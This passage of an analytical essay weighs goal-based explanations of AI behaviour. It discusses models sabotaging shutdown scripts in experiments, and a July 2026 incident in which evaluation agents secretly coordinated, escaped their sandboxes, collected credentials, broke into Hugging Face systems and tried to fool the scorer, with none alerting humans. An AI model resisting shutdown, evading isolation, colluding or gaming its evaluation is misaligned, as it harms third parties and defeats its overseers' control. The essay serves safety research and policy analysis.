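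The last two rows distinguish between the explanations. A system that valued its own survival should resist harder when it faces permanent replacement, and no less after it finishes the math. The three models did neither. These results count strongly against a robust survival drive in them, although they could still have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override.

But unclear priorities don't explain everything. When the Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own environment, it worked less well than their wording, so the models were sensitive to differences that a human reader might think trivial. Palisade's longer study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. Surprisingly,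 models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority, so moving the instruction there should have helped if the models had merely been unsure which instruction ranked higher. A wish to survive doesn't predict this result either.

Gemini's written reasoning suggests one more possibility, that it treated the whole thing as a puzzle. With no advance instruction, 33% of the noncompliant runs included reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With an instruction to comply, the figure was 89%. Since noncompliance had itself dropped from 93% of runs to 16%, this means that such reasoning actually became rarer overall, from about 31% of runs to about 14%. The instruction seems to have dealt with most of the other failures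 and left behind the runs in which the model was looking for a trick. (Another copy of Gemini did the classifying, and people checked a sample.)

A related idea is that training on problems with checkable answers leaves models acting as if a hidden grader were always about to score them. If so, models should allow the shutdown more often when the prompt describes doing so as the way to earn points. For a more direct test, researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to train one copy of a model to believe that graders reward finishing the task and another to believe that they reward allowing shutdown, and then give both the math problems.

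Even if unclear instructions set off the behavior, a goal may still explain what form it took. When Gemini was told to comply and didn't, it usually wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its work, though it could have responded to the conflict at random. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals favor similar means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system could work out that staying on is useful in each new task without a lasting goal of survival.

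People who worry about instrumental convergence therefore consider the rewording results irrelevant. They think the model avoided shutdown because shutdown interfered with its goal, and then complied because it gave even more weight to an explicit order. Their opponents reply that this makes the problem manageable, because if the goal comes from the prompt, the prompt can also limit it.

All of the Google DeepMind team's successful instructions mentioned shutdown, so they can't settle this argument. A better test would be to tell the model only that the user's intentions come before the task, and see whether it allows the shutdown. If it does, a general instruction might also cover situations that nobody thought of, whereas a list of unwanted actions is bound to leave some out. Researchers could also train a goal into the weights and then order a shutdown with no competing instruction in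 the prompt, so that the conflict couldn't come from the wording.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

The shutdown experiments used models that are now old, and only a few math problems were at stake. An incident in July 2026 involved much stronger models and real targets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific security flaw. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service that supplied software, and later used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13, they got into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, using login credentials that other people had left exposed.

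For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices, where they examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

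OpenAI explains this as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they had to reason.

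"It wants to pass the evaluation" explains this pattern well, because agents with a legitimate way to pass had less reason to look for another. It also fits what happened after OpenAI discovered an earlier break-in to the same internal service. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, and on July 7 it restarted the evaluations. By July 9, agents had found another way out, as Search does at the wall and Rule doesn't.

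The number of agents complicates the comparison, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, and if enough agents try everything within reach, one will eventually find a gap, even if none of them is looking for a way out. OpenAI found that this kind of probing had increased during the research model's training, which had sometimes rewarded it. The heuristic "when the usual tools don't work, try whatever else is there" could have produced much of the early activity.

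The devaluation test that psychologists use on rats could distinguish an agent that probes in order to pass from one that only has a habit of probing. When they learn that passing no longer matters, the first should stop probing and the second should continue.

### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

The two investigations also differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. These explanations lead to opposite predictions about an agent that already has the right answer.

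Many agents were in that position. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any of the tasks without doing the task. If they had only wanted answers, they could have submitted them and stopped. Instead, they spent days trying to make their work look legitimate, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they got each answer. We could predict those wasted days by supposing that the agents wanted to get past the scorer and believed it checked their methods, but not by supposing only that they wanted the answers. As with the mouse that never learns about walls, the better explanation includes a false belief as well as a goal.

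The agents' own reasoning suggests the same thing. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When required to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are uncertain because the researchers had little time to check them, the two motives were often hard to separate, and the classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, had powered some of the attackers and often sided with whichever agent it was reading about.

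An easy way to separate the explanations is to tell the agents, truthfully, that the scorer does not check their methods. If they were trying to get past the scorer, they should then submit the answers they have and leave Hugging Face alone. This test is no longer possible on the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI stopped running it on July 25 and locked away its weights. Wijk and colleagues could not query it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, and testing it would at least show whether the explanation holds for the smaller group.

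Unclear instructions explain little here, though they explain much about the shutdown experiments. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These agents had understood the prohibition, although a clearer one might still have helped.

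### Why the agents helped one another

Some of the agents' behavior doesn't fit a wish to pass their own evaluation. Agents shared discoveries they had no further use for. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might teach the others something, and a few of these permanently ended the volunteer's run.

Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, thinks that describing AI systems as human-like is useful here. People form groups, divide up work and make sacrifices for each other, so someone who expected the agents to act like people would not have been surprised. Someone who thinks of the agents as programs that respond to their training data needs a separate explanation for each behavior. Goedecke compares describing agents as human-like to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which can be useful even if no individual at Amazon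 has that desire.

The comparison has some merit, but "human-like" fits a wide range of behavior. Goedecke's list of successes includes agents that cooperated and agents that argued or refused, and people do all of these things. The description would be more informative if it helped us predict how many agents would do each, but it does this badly. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Among that many people who knew they were doing something wrong, we would expect at least one to tell somebody. The near-unanimity is less surprising given that almost all the agents were copies of the same network with similar instructions.

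OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes the agents cooperated because this habit carried over to situations where the tool was missing. Rao, in an AI-assisted essay, lists other possible explanations, such as imitating a role, general helpfulness and ordinary reciprocity. It's also possible that each agent treated the others as copies of itself and reasoned that they would make the same choice it did.

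These explanations lead to different predictions about when an agent will help. An agent that cooperates because its peers are copies should help less if the messages come from a different company's model. An agent that expects something in return should help less when its own run is about to end, but some agents tried to pass on what they knew just before they stopped. Training models with and without the collaboration tool would test OpenAI's explanation. The records from July can't test it, because the agents that helped each other had the same training, had the same kind of task and could read each other's messages.

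The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of AI "civilizations". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that the consciousness researcher Anil Seth called this description "dangerously misleading" because of the human language that runs through it. Rao makes the related point that a good comparison tends to suggest additional similarities. The agents did leave files for later agents to use, which resembles inheritance, but the word "civilization" also suggests that they felt loyalty or feared death, and the files are no evidence of either.

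### Did the agents have goals of their own?

One can accept that the agents pursued a goal but deny that it was the kind that makes AI dangerous in the usual arguments. The philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes goals that come with a task from those of evolved creatures, which persist across situations and include staying alive. He thinks the Hugging Face agents had only the first kind and no stake in their own survival. Rao similarly distinguishes independent planning, which clearly took place, from inventing a new final goal, which nobody has demonstrated in this case.

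The volunteers' behavior supports Boudry's view. An agent that values its own continuation, or even one that needs to keep running to pass its task, should avoid an experiment likely to end its run. The sacrifice was often small, because some volunteers had already concluded that they would fail anyway, and the agents who recruited them looked for candidates with little time left. Even so, self-preservation was a poor predictor of what the volunteers did.

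Instrumental convergence better explains how agents seek resources. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in getting shared infrastructure or credentials beyond their immediate needs. They had a narrow task but collected access that would be useful for almost any task, with no sign that they valued access for itself. So a goal limited to one task can still lead to a broad search for resources if the task is hard enough and the agent has days to work on it. Boudry's distinction is important for predicting what an agent will do after its task ends, but it is less reassuring about what the agent will do before then.

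One could rescue the prediction about self-preservation by treating the group as the agent. A group loses little when one member stops, and the agents did rebuild their message board after OpenAI took down an earlier one. The group may even be the better description. But we have to choose between the individual and the group before looking at the evidence. Otherwise the theory is confirmed whether an agent protects or sacrifices itself, and it explains no more than saying that a lectern stays where it is because it wants to. Rao makes a similar complaint about commentators who took the agents' false belief about the scorer as a further sign of sophisticated reasoning.

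The group account could be tested in a case where the individual's task conflicts with the group's project. For example, an experimenter could give an agent a solvable task and enough time that it was certain to pass, along with a request from the board that it could meet only by failing. An agent that was serving the group would accept if enough others stood to gain, while one that helps only when its own task is already hopeless would refuse.

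### What goal language does to policy

How to describe the agents also became a political question. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) uses Dennett's distinction between the intentional stance and the design stance. He often asks what a model is trying to do, but he objects that the AI industry treats this as the only question worth asking. Attributing an action to the model, he argues, leaves out the people who decided how to build, train and test it, and lawmakers end up regulating a product instead of a company.

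The public statements after the incident give him some support. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the models as acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" and a Hugging Face employee's remark that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both may well be accurate, but neither explains why a test of hacking skills included tasks that nobody could solve, or why the agents could reach a shared service. On June 27, almost two weeks before the main attack began, a monitoring tool led OpenAI's staff to agents that were using that service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. No account of the agents' goals will explain that decision, which is the kind a regulator can address.

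Salvaggio's alternative gives wrong predictions if we apply it too simply, as he partly acknowledges when he warns against a strict design stance. OpenAI designed the evaluation for agents to use one specified flaw, so anyone who assumed "They will do what the evaluation was designed for" would have predicted that the agents would stay in their isolated environments. The behavior OpenAI rewarded in training is a better guide than its intentions. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software but instead copied the original from a place it wasn't supposed to reach. The agent got the reward, and training strengthened the behavior.

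The two descriptions imply different measures for someone writing rules, and the results of those measures are also how to compare the descriptions. If the setup was the main cause, removing the unsolvable tasks and the shared service should bring the break-ins close to zero. If the agents would look for another way to raise their scores whatever the setup, some break-ins should turn up elsewhere. OpenAI's drop of over a hundredfold with the ChatGPT program and system prompt shows that the setup makes an enormous difference, but not which part of it was responsible. The remaining cases still matter for a product with a very large number of users.

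### Unused ability and inconsistent errors

Single incidents are a poor basis for judging how well goal descriptions work in general, because people rarely report on agents that did nothing unusual. Researchers have tried to measure more broadly how fully models pursue the goals they are given and whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities toward a goal, and most of the models they tested fell short on some tasks. The research model in the July incident seems to have had the opposite tendency, since OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task.

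A high score on this measure can come from undesirable behavior. Suppose a model can solve ten math problems and a shutdown message arrives after the third. If it allows the shutdown, it scores 0.3, but if it sabotages the shutdown script and finishes, it scores 1. The obedient model looks less goal-directed only because the measure counts the instruction to solve the problems and ignores the instruction to allow shutdown. Before attributing a low score to a lack of effort, we have to check whether something else in the prompt gave the model a reason to stop.

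Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose errors serve no goal. They run a model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results scatter. Then

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

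If the right answer is 10 and a model alternates between 12 and 14, its average is 13. The squared bias is 9 and the variance is 1, so its incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total error, is 0.1. If it alternates between 7 and 13, its average is right, so all the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

One study found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers infer that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, describing a model as an optimizer would predict its failures less well on longer tasks, where people most want to use that description.

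However, low incoherence isn't evidence of a goal. Rule has zero incoherence when it pushes against the same wall every time, yet it has never compared two outcomes. High incoherence doesn't rule out a goal either, because the result depends on what we score. The agents at Hugging Face tried many different approaches, so they would look incoherent if we scored their individual actions, but very consistent if we scored only whether each agent joined the attack.

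If joining counts as 1 and staying out, the right choice, counts as 0, and p is the share of agents that joined, then the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so the incoherence, which is the variance's share of the total, is 1 − p. Over 90% of the active agents joined, so the incoherence was below 0.1. Agents were also more likely to take part in the board the longer they reasoned, so the same calculation for taking part gives an incoherence that falls with longer reasoning, the opposite of what Hägele and colleagues found.

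However, the agents were reading each other's messages. If most of them followed the first few, they would look consistent even if those few had acted arbitrarily. Hägele and colleagues' measure assumes that the runs are independent. Applying it properly would require giving the same unsolvable task to many agents that can't communicate, letting them work for different lengths of time, and checking whether they keep arriving at the same kind of cheating.
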